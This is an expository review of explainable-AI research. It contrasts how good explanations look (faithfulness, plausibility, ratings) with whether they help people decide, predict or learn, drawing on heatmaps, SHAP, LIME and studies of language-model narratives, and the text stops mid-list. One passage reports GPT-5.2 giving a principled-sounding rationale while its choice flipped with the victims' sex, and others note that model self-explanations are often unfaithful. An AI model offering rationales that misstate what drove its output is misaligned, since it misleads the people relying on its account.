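# Explanation quality and explanation usefulness: evidence from visual and written explanations of AI systems

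## The question and the kinds of explanation it concerns

Explainable AI is the part of machine-learning research that tries to tell people why a model produced a particular output. Deep neural networks and large collections of decision trees compute their outputs from so many numbers that nobody can find the reason by inspecting the model. Developers therefore add an explanation, which is information that accompanies the output and accounts for it, such as colours over a photograph, a table of numbers or a paragraph of prose. Researchers have done a lot to make explanations accurate, clear and convincing, but much less to check whether the people who must act on the output do better with the explanation than without it.

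In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) asked online participants to guess a stranger's age from a photograph, shown with a model's estimate and a heatmap. The heatmap was the same photograph with colour over the pixels that counted most towards the estimate. Participants could adopt the model's estimate, ignore it or choose a number between it and their own guess. The heatmaps for the best model were strongest around the eyes, then along lines anywhere on the face, then around the mouth and nose, which is roughly where a person would look too.

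This heatmap could be good in at least two ways. It is faithful if the coloured pixels are the ones that drove the estimate, and plausible if the colours look sensible to the viewer. A heatmap can be faithful without being plausible. If a model had learned to estimate age from the wallpaper, a faithful heatmap would colour the wallpaper and look absurd.

The heatmap's usefulness depends instead on whether it brings the person's guess closer to the true age than the number 41 alone would have. If the colour sits on a shadow across the cheek, the viewer might suspect that the model mistook the shadow for a wrinkle, and guess lower. But it is just as easy to imagine the heatmap not helping, because knowing that the model relied on the skin around the eyes doesn't tell the viewer whether that skin is 41 or 51 years old.

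Explanation quality means how well an explanation scores on a property of its own, such as faithfulness, or on people's opinion of it. Explanation usefulness means the measured improvement in what people do or can predict when they have the explanation, compared with when they don't. Participants' reports that a heatmap helped them are opinions, so they count as evidence about quality.

### Heatmaps

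A heatmap is a picture of a feature attribution, which assigns each part of the input a score for its share of the output. In a photograph, the parts are pixels. Chu and colleagues computed their attributions with integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*.

The method needs a baseline, an input that stands for "nothing there". For images this is usually a black picture. The computer then moves in a straight line from the black picture to the photograph, brightening every pixel in proportion, and at each step records the gradient for each pixel, meaning how much the output would move if that pixel changed slightly. A pixel's contribution is its average gradient along the way, multiplied by the difference between its final value and its baseline value:

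contribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model, x the photograph, x′ the baseline, and α runs from 0 to 1 along the line. The gradient at the photograph alone can miss a feature's contribution, because the output may have levelled off by then. Suppose an output climbs from 0 to 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 1, and stays flat afterwards. At a feature value of 2 the gradient is zero, although the feature caused the entire rise. Averaging the gradient along the line captures the rise, and the contributions add up exactly to the difference between the outputs for the photograph and the baseline.

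A heatmap shows the viewer less than this. Chu and colleagues took the absolute value of each contribution before colouring the pixels, so a bright patch beside the eye shows that the region mattered. It doesn't show whether the region raised or lowered the estimate, which someone trying to correct the figure of 41 would want to know.

### SHAP and LIME

Most of the written explanations that researchers have tested start from another attribution method, SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) set out in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It has an additive form:

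prediction = base value + sum of the contributions of all features

The base value is the prediction one would expect from the model without knowing any feature of the case. To find a feature's contribution, imagine revealing the features one at a time and noting how far the expected prediction moves at each step. The size of a step depends on what came before it, so SHAP averages over every possible order. In symbols, with F now the full set of features and f(S) the expected prediction when only the features in S are known, the contribution of feature i is

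φᵢ = Σ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves i out. This is the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for splitting a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee show that no other additive attribution meets three conditions at once. The contributions must add up to the output, an absent feature must get zero, and a feature's contribution must not fall when the model changes so as to depend on it more.

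*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) includes a complete case from its experiments on energy forecasts. The model predicts one French household's electricity use for a week in November 2009. Its nine features are the household's electricity use in each of the seven preceding weeks (numbered from lag 1, the most recent, to lag 7), the week of the year and the number of public holidays.

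| Term | Contribution (kWh) | Running total (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | | 177.366 |
| Week of year (46) | +24.032 | 201.398 |
| Lag 6 | −13.501 | 187.897 |
| Lag 1 | −11.754 | 176.143 |
| Lag 2 | +3.363 | 179.506 |
| Lag 7 | −3.246 | 176.260 |
| Lag 4 | −2.308 | 173.952 |
| Lag 5 | +1.771 | 175.723 |
| Lag 3 | −0.263 | 175.460 |
| Public holidays | −0.019 | 175.441 |

The three large terms take the total from 177.37 to 176.14. The other six nearly cancel out, summing to −0.70, which brings the total to the model's prediction of 175.44 kWh. The household used 208.20 kWh that week, almost 33 kWh more than predicted. An attribution can therefore account exactly for a model's prediction without showing that the prediction is wrong.

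Even an attribution that is exact about the model depends on choices that the reader rarely sees. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients give the first number all the credit, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from baseline to input. The Shapley method gives each number half, because whichever number changes second produces the whole rise. Both attributions add up to the full rise of 1. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that asking which of two such methods is correct is usually ill-posed, since each defines a feature's importance differently. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction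 was below 0.5. Anyone who claims that an attribution is of high quality therefore has to state the measure they used.

LIME, the other widely used method, is older and more improvised. As described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), it makes many copies of the input with some parts removed and records the model's output for each. It then fits a weighted sum to those outputs, counting copies close to the original more heavily. The weights of that sum are the explanation. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has flu. Sneezing and headache count for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counts against it, and a doctor can compare that list with medical knowledge. The fitted sum only has to match the model near this patient, a property the paper calls local fidelity. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME has the same additive form as SHAP,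 but that its default settings don't recover the Shapley values, so its contributions may fail to add up to the output.

### Explanations in words

A table like the one above is not much use to a householder. Since 2023 several groups have asked language models to turn such tables into prose, called narrative explanations. The prompt in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) introduces the data, explains what SHAP values are, and supplies the table, the model's prediction and whether it was right. It then asks for a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences that covers only the largest contributions and ends with a summary. Martens and colleagues included the length limit and the summary partly because both can make a narrative more persuasive.

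Lukassen and colleagues print six bullet points that the language model GPT-4o wrote about the November forecast. The bullets restate the base value and the three largest contributions, but leave out the six small ones. They also describe the seasonal effect as raising the forecast "slightly", though at +24.0 kWh it is the largest contribution in the table. According to the last bullet, the reader can trust the forecast to within about 25 kWh, but it was off by 33 kWh. One week proves little, since a model with an average error of 20.55 kWh will sometimes miss by that much. The example does show that a written explanation can omit or misdescribe what is in the table even when every number it gives is right.

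The language model can also add information. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) counts a text as a narrative only if it links features to the decision by cause and effect, and as a description if it merely restates the scores. By that standard, GPT-4o's bullets are mostly description. But Sarpong and Commey stress that attributions generally record associations, and become causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. A language model that explains the scores in terms of causes is therefore adding claims that were not in the table.

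*From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of the same forecasting task, had language models rate explanations on accuracy, helpfulness and relevance to lay and expert readers. Explanations written from SHAP values averaged 4.28 out of 5, and those written without any attribution averaged 4.24. If the writer is good, the attribution table seems to make little difference to the scores, at least with these judges.

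A language model can also explain its own answer by giving a rationale with it. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that such rationales are highly plausible but questionably faithful, because the model generates them by the same process as the answer, without access to a record of how it produced the answer. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that one way of prompting brought self-explanations closer to human reasoning but made them less faithful.

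Such explanations can still contain information about how a model will behave. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether reading a model's rationales helped a second language model predict the first one's answers to slightly changed questions. It did for all 18 models tested. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11 to 37% of the room left for improvement. But between 5 and 15% of the rationales led every predicting model to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between going straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It went straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the sexes were swapped. Because the readers in this study were language models, the results show that the rationales contain information, but not whether a person would extract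 it.

### Three readings of "come apart"

People who say that an explanation's quality and its usefulness differ may mean any of three claims, which vary a lot in strength. The weakest is that quality is not sufficient for usefulness, so a good explanation may fail to help. A stronger claim is that the two are uncorrelated, so better explanations help no more than worse ones. The strongest is that they are opposed, so better explanations help less or do harm. In the invented table below, four explanations keep the same quality scores, and each of the last three columns shows their gains in a different hypothetical case. Gains are extra correct decisions, in percentage points, compared with showing the model's output alone.

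| Explanation | Quality (1–5) | Not sufficient | Not correlated | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | +4 | +8 |
| B | 3 | +4 | 0 | +4 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 5 | +8 | +4 | −4 |

In the "not sufficient" world, explanation C is less useful than its score suggests, but a developer who picks the top-scoring explanation still gets a useful one. In the "not correlated" world, the scores don't predict usefulness, and picking A works as well as picking D. In the "opposed" world, the top-scoring explanation is the least useful of the four.

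A single highly rated explanation that brings no gain is enough to support the first claim. The second and third need explanations of several quality levels, tested on the same task. An experiment where a good explanation made people do worse than no explanation doesn't by itself support opposition, since a bad explanation might have made them do even worse.

### Three levels of evaluation

The distinction goes back to Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017). *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* sorts evaluations by who takes part and what they do. In functionally grounded evaluation, researchers compute a formal property of an explanation, such as how few features it uses, without human participants. In human-grounded evaluation, people, often lay people, do a simplified task. In application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do the real task, for example doctors making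 diagnoses.

Unlike this report, they also use "quality" to mean an explanation's effect on the end task. Their middle level, human-grounded tests, includes measures of both quality and usefulness as defined above, so saying that an explanation was tested with people does not specify which was measured. One of their examples asks people to choose the better of two explanations, which measures opinion. Another, forward simulation, asks people to predict the model's output from the input and the explanation, which measures something they can do.

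Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted the levels of evaluation to inform one another, and listed as an open problem the question of which computed properties can stand in for which real tasks. That question is still mostly unanswered. According to *Position* (2026), researchers often optimise faithfulness scores without checking whether the scores correlate with any benefit in real use. The paper proposes treating each such property as a hypothesis to test against a specific human task. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) brings together eleven surveys from 2021 to 2025, which show that researchers strongly favour tests without people.

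In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 mentioned some kind of human evaluation in their titles or abstracts, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had carried one out. The true share is probably higher, because the keyword search would have missed papers that described their participants in other words. But Suh, Hurley and colleagues note that even a tenfold undercount would only bring it to 7%. In many of the 128, researchers asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable.

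## What it means for an explanation to be good

When researchers call an explanation good, they are usually relying on one of four measurements: an estimate of its faithfulness, its agreement with what human annotators marked as the right reasons, ratings of the explanation itself, or users' reported satisfaction. These measurements can give opposite results for the same explanation, as they do for a model that Ribeiro and colleagues built to tell huskies from wolves.

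### The husky and the wolf

Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, deliberately trained this classifier to be bad. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the model predicted "wolf" whenever the picture had snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal.

Researchers showed 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course ten predictions from a model that classified photographs as wolves or huskies. Eight predictions were right, but the model had classified a husky on snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The researchers asked the students whether they trusted the model to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they showed the same photographs with LIME explanations and asked again. The number who trusted the model fell from 10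 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25. There was no comparison group, and some students might have noticed the snow on a second look without the explanations, but that is unlikely to account for a rise this large.

The explanation was implausible because snow is a bad reason to call a dog a wolf, but it was faithful and helped the students find the fault.

Another method, applied to the same model, might colour the husky's muzzle and ears. Most people would find this heatmap convincing because they would look there themselves, but it would be false, since the model's prediction does not depend on the animal. A student who believed it would have more reason to trust the model and would be less likely to find the fault.

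### Faithfulness scores

Ribeiro and colleagues knew what their model relied on because they had planted the fault. Usually nobody knows what a model relies on, so researchers have to estimate faithfulness. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews these estimates and distinguishes tests that alter the input from tests that measure overlap with a known region.

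To run a deletion test, a researcher hides the parts that the explanation ranks highest and records how far the model's output falls. For text classifiers, researchers often report two numbers:

comprehensiveness = output for the whole input − output with the highlighted parts removed

sufficiency = output for the whole input − output for the highlighted parts alone

If the highlighted parts drive the output, comprehensiveness is high and sufficiency is close to zero. The same calculation applies to images. In the invented example below, the snow model gives "wolf" a probability of 0.90 for the husky photograph.

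| Heatmap | Output with highlighted parts removed | Output for highlighted parts alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the snow | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| On the husky | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.65 |

The snow heatmap does better on both numbers, as it should. But a researcher can't remove snow from a photograph without putting something in its place. If the replacement is black, the output should fall. If it is white, the model will probably still output "wolf", because it responds to any light background, so the faithful heatmap will get a bad score. Baer and colleagues list this sensitivity to how the input is altered as a known weakness of deletion tests. They add that results can differ between predicted classes, and that different versions of the test can give conflicting results.

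The overlap approach requires a region, or a set of words, that the researcher already knows to matter. Precision is the share of the highlighted area that lies inside the region, and recall is the share of the region that is highlighted. Ribeiro and colleagues measured recall on reviews of books and DVDs. They trained simple classifiers that used at most ten words of any review, so they knew exactly which words mattered. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. This test is clean, but it only covers models simple enough to understand without LIME.

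For more complex models, researchers typically generate artificial data with one informative region and assume that an accurate model must be using it. Baer and colleagues point out that high accuracy doesn't guarantee this. Someone testing the husky model could easily assume that the animal is the region that matters. The false heatmap on the muzzle would then get a high overlap score and the faithful one on the snow would get a score near zero, which reverses the ranking from the deletion test.

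### Agreement with human annotations

In that last case the researcher has measured agreement with a person's idea of the right reason. Many researchers measure this deliberately and call it plausibility. For text, annotators mark the words that justify a label, such as "great movie" in a positive film review, and the score is how well those words match the ones the explanation ranks highest. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (Resck, Raimundo and Poco, 2024) compares two explanations of such a review, one that highlights the words a person would choose and one that highlights irrelevant words. Both may be faithful, since a model can classify a review correctly using irrelevant words.

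If so, a low plausibility score indicates a fault in the model. Resck and colleagues therefore kept the explanation methods and changed how the classifiers were trained. They added a term that rewards a classifier for recognising the label from only the words the annotators marked, and penalises it for finding the same label in random words from the text. This made the explanations considerably more plausible, usually with a small loss of accuracy. Similarly, the husky model could be retrained until it relied on the animal, and a heatmap highlighting the muzzle would then be faithful as well as plausible.

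### Ratings of images, and a score trained on them

People can also rate a finished explanation instead of marking the right reasons in advance. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2026) introduces PASTA, the largest collection of such ratings for images. It covers 1,000 images and 20 explanation methods, some of which produce heatmaps while others list the concepts behind a prediction. Twenty-four trained annotators gave about 633,000 ratings, with five people answering each question about each explanation.

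The annotators saw the image, the model's prediction and the explanation. They rated whether the explanation matched how they would explain the predicted class, whether it could be trusted, whether it was easy to understand, and whether people of any background could understand it. In two further questions, they rated how much the explanation changed after the researchers altered the image. Annotators generally preferred heatmaps to lists of concepts.

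Kazmierczak and colleagues then trained a network to predict the ratings, so that developers could score new explanations without recruiting annotators. On the question about whether an explanation matched the annotator's own, the best version's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the most common of the five ratings. A single annotator's ratings had a correlation of 0.84. This comparison slightly favors the annotators, because each one's vote helps decide which rating is most common. On the question about how easy the explanation was to understand, the correlations were 0.25 for the network and 0.72 for a single annotator.

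The network receives the label and the picture with the heatmap drawn over it. It gets no information about how the model reached its prediction, so it would give a heatmap on the husky's muzzle the same score whether the model relied on the muzzle or the snow.

One of their experiments shows what can happen when a developer optimises for such a score. RISE, a heatmap method, hides random parts of an image and favours the masks that keep the model's output for the class high. Kazmierczak and colleagues mixed this criterion with the predicted human rating in varying proportions. For an image that the model had labelled "home or hotel", they obtained these results:

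| Weight on the predicted rating | Faithfulness score | Predicted rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.098 | 4.13 |
| 0.7 | 0.087 | 4.19 |
| 1 | 0.033 | 4.32 |

When all the weight was on the predicted rating, the heatmap marked areas that the model had not relied on and missed some that it had. This is about the closest documented case to the imaginary muzzle heatmap, but it is only one image. In the paper's only other printed example, faithfulness hardly changed (0.069, 0.073 and 0.067) while the predicted rating rose from 2.82 to 3.15. When the predicted rating was used only to choose the best of several existing heatmaps for each image, average faithfulness was 0.063, against 0.058 for all the heatmaps together. In these results, a developer can infer very little about faithfulness from a higher predicted rating, and faithfulness seems likely to suffer only when an explanation is built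 for ratings alone.

### Ratings of text by language models

Written explanations are now often rated by a language model. The most systematic example is the study of household energy forecasts in *From XAI to Stories*. Lukassen and colleagues varied the forecasting model, the attribution method (SHAP, LIME or none), the language model that wrote the explanation, and the prompt, for three different weeks. After leaving out combinations that made no sense, they had 660 explanations, each of at most six bullet points and 200 words.

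Two language models, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, scored each explanation from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Each judge worked through a list of evaluation steps and then assigned a probability to every possible score. The final score is the average weighted by those probabilities. If a judge puts 70% on a score of 4 and 30% on 5, the explanation gets 4.3. The table gives the average scores for each writer.

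| Criterion | What the judges rated | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether the text represents the supplied data correctly | 4.71 | 4.73 | 4.18 |
| Lay relevance | Whether it helps a non-technical user to understand and trust the forecast | 4.72 | 4.20 | 4.05 |
| Expert relevance | Whether it has enough technical depth for a machine-learning expert | 4.45 | 3.95 | 3.39 |
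| Helpfulness | Whether a non-technical user could tell how accurate the forecast is | 4.78 | 4.28 | 3.99 |

In their follow-up, Lukassen and colleagues summarise these results as scores of 4.0 to 4.8 for plausibility, coherence and comprehensibility. Most of the averages are in that range, but these names don't match the criteria the judges applied.

The criteria also measure less than their names suggest. Under the instructions, judges scoring accuracy had to consider only the supplied information and could not penalise gaps. Explanations written without attributions could not misreport any, and they averaged 4.49 for accuracy, compared with 4.53 for those written from SHAP values. A high score means that the writer reported the supplied material correctly, not that the explanation describes what drove the forecast.

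To rate helpfulness, the judges had to imagine being a user with no background in statistics. They looked for cues such as past error rates and ranges, but never had to estimate a forecast's error themselves. An explanation with a clear but overconfident range could therefore be rated as helpful.

The choice of language model used to write the explanations affected the scores most, accounting for between 20% and 50% of the variation, depending on the criterion. The attributions had a detectable effect only on expert relevance, where they accounted for about 2%. Explanations of forecasts from SARIMAX, a classical statistical model whose coefficients a statistician can read directly, received the lowest ratings. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that language models have seen more text about feature importance than about such coefficients, though they didn't test this.

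Some of the writers' advantage may come from the judges, because language models tend to give higher scores to text from their own model family. DeepSeek-R1 was both a writer and a judge, and the other judge, GPT-4, is from the same family as GPT-4o. Neither judge was from Llama-3-8B's family. Averaging the two judges' scores reduces this bias for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o but does not help Llama. In earlier tests on other kinds of text, scores from this judging procedure had a rank correlation of 0.51 with human judgements, about the same as PASTA's network achieved on its best question.

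### Users' satisfaction

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, distinguish an explanation's goodness from user satisfaction. Independent researchers who are not users themselves judge goodness from a checklist. Satisfaction is the degree to which users feel that they understand the system, and is meant to be reported by people who have used it.

Their Explanation Satisfaction Scale has eight statements, and users say how strongly they agree with each on a scale from 1 to 5:

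- I understand how the system works.
- The explanation is satisfying.
- It has sufficient detail.
- It seems complete.
- It tells me how to use the system.
- It is useful to my goals.
- It shows me how accurate the system is.
- It lets me judge when I should trust the system and when I shouldn't.

(The wording here is slightly shortened.) The last four concern usefulness, but a user can strongly agree that an explanation shows when to trust the system and still trust it at the wrong times.

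To check that people can use the scale to tell good explanations from bad ones, Hoffman and colleagues asked eight volunteers to rate explanations of everyday technology. One bad explanation was that computers forecast a hurricane's path by looking up the path that past hurricanes most often took from the same starting point. This is wrong but easy to follow, and it might well satisfy a reader who knew nothing about forecasting. The volunteers rated the good versions higher on average, but with so few people the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

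Even so, this scale has had more testing than most. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, note that researchers typically rate explanatory systems on scales they made up themselves, without evidence that the scales measure what they are meant to. Adding more questions may not help much. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), people rated 30 counterfactual explanations, which state what would have to change for the model to give a different output. Their ratings of feasibility, consistency, completeness and trust mostly rose and fell with their satisfaction. Explanations that are good in one way may tend to be good in others, or people may form one general impression and report it several times.

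### Whether quality already includes usefulness

Some researchers would reject the distinction between quality and usefulness. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an explanation as an attempt to fill the gap between what someone understands and what they need to understand for their purpose, so its quality depends on that gap. An engineer looking for a fault may insist on faithfulness, while a layperson making a quick decision may give up some of it for brevity. Hoffman and colleagues go further, arguing that whether a statement is an explanation at all depends on the needs and goals of the person receiving it. If they are right, an explanation that doesn't help that person can't be a good one.

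This is a reasonable way to use the word, and it is close to how Doshi-Velez and Kim used it. But the published scores still don't measure fitness for a purpose. A computer can run a deletion test without any user. PASTA's annotators only rated the explanations, and the judges of the 660 energy explanations never had to act on a forecast. Lukassen and colleagues say that they measured quality, not utility, and that nobody had tested whether people decide better with the explanations that scored highest. If quality includes fitness for purpose, these scores measure only part of it, and we still have to ask whether they predict the rest.

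The people who make the objection seem to accept this. Liao and colleagues separate the criteria for a good explanation from outcomes such as finding bugs or making better decisions. Hoffman and colleagues propose separate measures for satisfaction, understanding and performance, and present the idea that satisfying explanations lead to better performance as a hypothesis. Baer and colleagues also treat the idea that faithfulness leads to users' understanding as an assumption, and tested it in an experiment with 200 people.

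The objection is stronger against ratings where people directly judge fitness, such as the statement "useful to my goals" or the helpfulness criterion for the energy explanations. People might be fairly good at telling whether an explanation serves their purpose, in which case a cheap questionnaire could replace an expensive experiment. But establishing this requires both their questionnaire answers and a record of what the same people later got right or wrong.

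## What it means for an explanation to be useful

An explanation can be useful for one task and not for another. Researchers have mostly studied four outcomes: how accurate people's decisions are, whether they overrule the model at the right times, how well they can predict its outputs, and what they have learned once the explanation is taken away.

### More accurate decisions

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. Eighteen participants worked alone and got 46% of the answers right. Nineteen saw a simulated AI's recommendations and got 68% right. Another 65 saw both recommendations and explanations, which either listed the ingredients the AI had recognised or showed four similar meals, and they got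 74% right.

The explanations' usefulness here is the 6-point gain from 68% with the recommendation alone to 74% with an explanation added. Comparing 74% with the 46% reached without either would credit the explanations with 28 points, although 22 of those came from the recommendation. The comparison group therefore needs to be in a prediction-only condition, where people see the model's output without an explanation. Nineteen people is a small group, but a repeat of the experiment gave the same main results.

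The simulated AI was right 75% of the time, so participants could have done as well as the group that saw explanations by accepting every recommendation without reading anything.

### Following the model and overruling it

People can do better than a model only by overruling it when it is wrong and following it when it is right. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure appropriate reliance, defines it as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly.

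*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that if a doctor and a model both classify a mole as malignant, their final answers don't show whether the doctor relied on the model. Many experimenters therefore ask people for a decision before and after showing them the model's advice, and look at the cases where the person and the model disagreed at first.

Scoring people by how each case turned out can also be unfair. Suppose a model recommends a biopsy for patients who have a 70% chance of disease. Three in ten will be healthy, and a doctor who followed the advice would be scored as over-relying on the model in those cases, even though following it was the best choice on the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance has no formal statistical basis and can lead to contradictions. It proposes measuring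 how often people follow the model separately from how well they tell one case from another.

### Predicting the model

People sometimes need to predict what a model will do, for example before they use it. One test of whether they can is forward simulation, which Doshi-Velez and Kim listed among their human-grounded evaluations. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes it from counterfactual simulation, in which people see an input, the output and perhaps an explanation, and then predict what the model would do if the input were changed. For the classifier that relied on snow to identify wolves, a forward test might ask people how it will label a new photograph of a husky, and a counterfactual test might ask how it would label the same husky on grass.

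*Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) describes a forward test in four steps. Participants study 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predict its output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They study the same 16 examples again, now with explanations, and predict the same new inputs a second time. The improvement between the two rounds of prediction measures what the explanations added. Anyone who can do the task can predict an accurate model fairly well without understanding it, so the researchers also tried to make sure that nobody could succeed by giving the true answer every time.

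For written explanations, *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) sets two requirements. An explanation should be general, so that readers can infer the model's output for inputs other than the one explained, and precise, so that those inferences are correct. If a reader cannot infer anything about a new input, the definition counts that input as unsimulatable rather than requiring a guess.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), Hong and Roth showed 28 people GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions and asked them to predict its answers to follow-up questions. Participants got 61.4% right without GPT-4's explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also answered the follow-up question. But a convincing detail could also mislead participants. One read an explanation that compared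 mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would call police work dangerous.

An explanation's usefulness can also depend on the reader. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used five language models as readers and tested explanations from two other models, before and after training. The original explanations didn't help. After training, the explanations helped the weaker readers but made the stronger ones worse, because they contained confident, specific claims about what would change the model's answer, and many of these were wrong. Believing these claims presumably hurt strong readers more because weak readers would have guessed badly anyway. Results from one kind of reader may therefore not apply to another.

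A person who can predict a model's outputs may still not know when to trust it. They might foresee every output, including every mistake, without knowing which ones are mistakes. Liao and colleagues make a related point about uncertainty and suggest asking people directly whether a given prediction is uncertain.

### Learning

An explanation can also make people better at the task itself. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested this by asking participants which of two meals contained more of a nutrient. The questions covered eight facts, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat, with three questions for each fact. Participants answered the first question alone, the second with help, and the third alone. Their improvement from the first question to the second is the immediate gain, and their improvement from the first to the third is what they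 learned.

Gajos and Mamykina express each improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible:

normalised gain = (later score − first score) / (1 − first score)

A participant who goes from 50% to 75% has a gain of 0.5. If the score falls, the change is divided by the first score instead. The table compares three kinds of help with a baseline in which participants only found out afterwards whether they had been right. Each row comes from a separate experiment with 221 to 268 people.

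| Help with the second question | Immediate gain | Baseline | Learning | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.341 | 0.167 | 0.206 | 0.189 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 0.391 | 0.110 | 0.121 | 0.157 |
| Explanation without a recommendation | 0.422 | 0.158 | 0.342 | 0.138 |

All three kinds of help improved people's immediate answers, but people learned more than the baseline group only when they had to work out the answer from the explanation. Gajos and Mamykina suspect that people who are handed an answer don't think much about the reasons for it. The learning result held when they repeated the third experiment.

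The immediate gains in the first two rows are weak evidence that the explanations helped, because no group saw a recommendation without an explanation. The simulated AI was also always right, so the experiments couldn't test whether people would notice its mistakes.

Later work has treated improving people's own skill as a goal in itself. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), participants choose exercise for fictional people such as Natalie, who is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. An ordinary explanation lists the reasons pilates suits her, while a contrastive one gives the reasons it suits her better than resistance training, which many people would choose. The idea is that people learn more when an explanation addresses the mistake they were likely to make.

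### One explanation, three results

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) measured several outcomes at once. In its first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with a model's help. Some of those saw only the model's price, while others also saw the arithmetic behind it, such as $350,000 for every bathroom. One version of the model used two features and another used eight, but both gave the same price for nearly every apartment. Participants first guessed the model's prediction, then saw it, and then gave their own estimate.

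People who saw the arithmetic of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. On ordinary apartments, however, their own estimates were no closer to the model's than those of people who saw only the prices from the eight-feature model. The model was more accurate than they were, so they would have done better to follow it.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because of the bathrooms. Seeing the model's arithmetic should have helped participants spot this, but those who saw it stayed closer to the inflated price than those who didn't. The same thing happened when another 750 people did the task with lower prices. In a later experiment, the difference almost disappeared when participants saw a note about the strange layout, which suggests that people had been too busy with the numbers to notice it.

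Showing people the model's arithmetic helped them predict its output, did not affect how closely they followed it on ordinary apartments, and made them worse at correcting a large mistake. A researcher who had tested only whether people could predict the model would have called the explanation useful.

### Perceived usefulness

Many researchers measure perceived usefulness by asking people whether an explanation helped. In the meal study, Buçinca and colleagues had participants rate how much the AI had helped them from 1 to 5. The average was 3.26 without explanations and 3.78 with them. Actual usefulness, measured by accuracy, also rose, from 68% to 74%. But most participants found the ingredient lists more helpful than the similar meals, even though participants did worse with the lists when the AI was wrong.

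Confidence is also a rating. In Hong and Roth's study, people's average confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5 when they saw GPT-4's explanations, while their accuracy rose by two percentage points. Judged by confidence alone, the explanations would have looked very successful.

Perceived usefulness still matters, because people may ignore an explanation they find unhelpful.

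### Putting a number on usefulness

A gain of one percentage point may be disappointing, or it may be nearly all that any explanation could have achieved. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, which they revised in 2026, provide a way to tell these cases apart. They borrow it from decision theory and describe each task with four elements:

- The state is the fact that the person doesn't know, such as whether a patient has a disease.
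- The action is what the person chooses, such as whether to do a biopsy.
- The utility is the score for each combination of action and state.
- The signal is the information available beforehand, such as the patient's X-ray, the model's output and an explanation.

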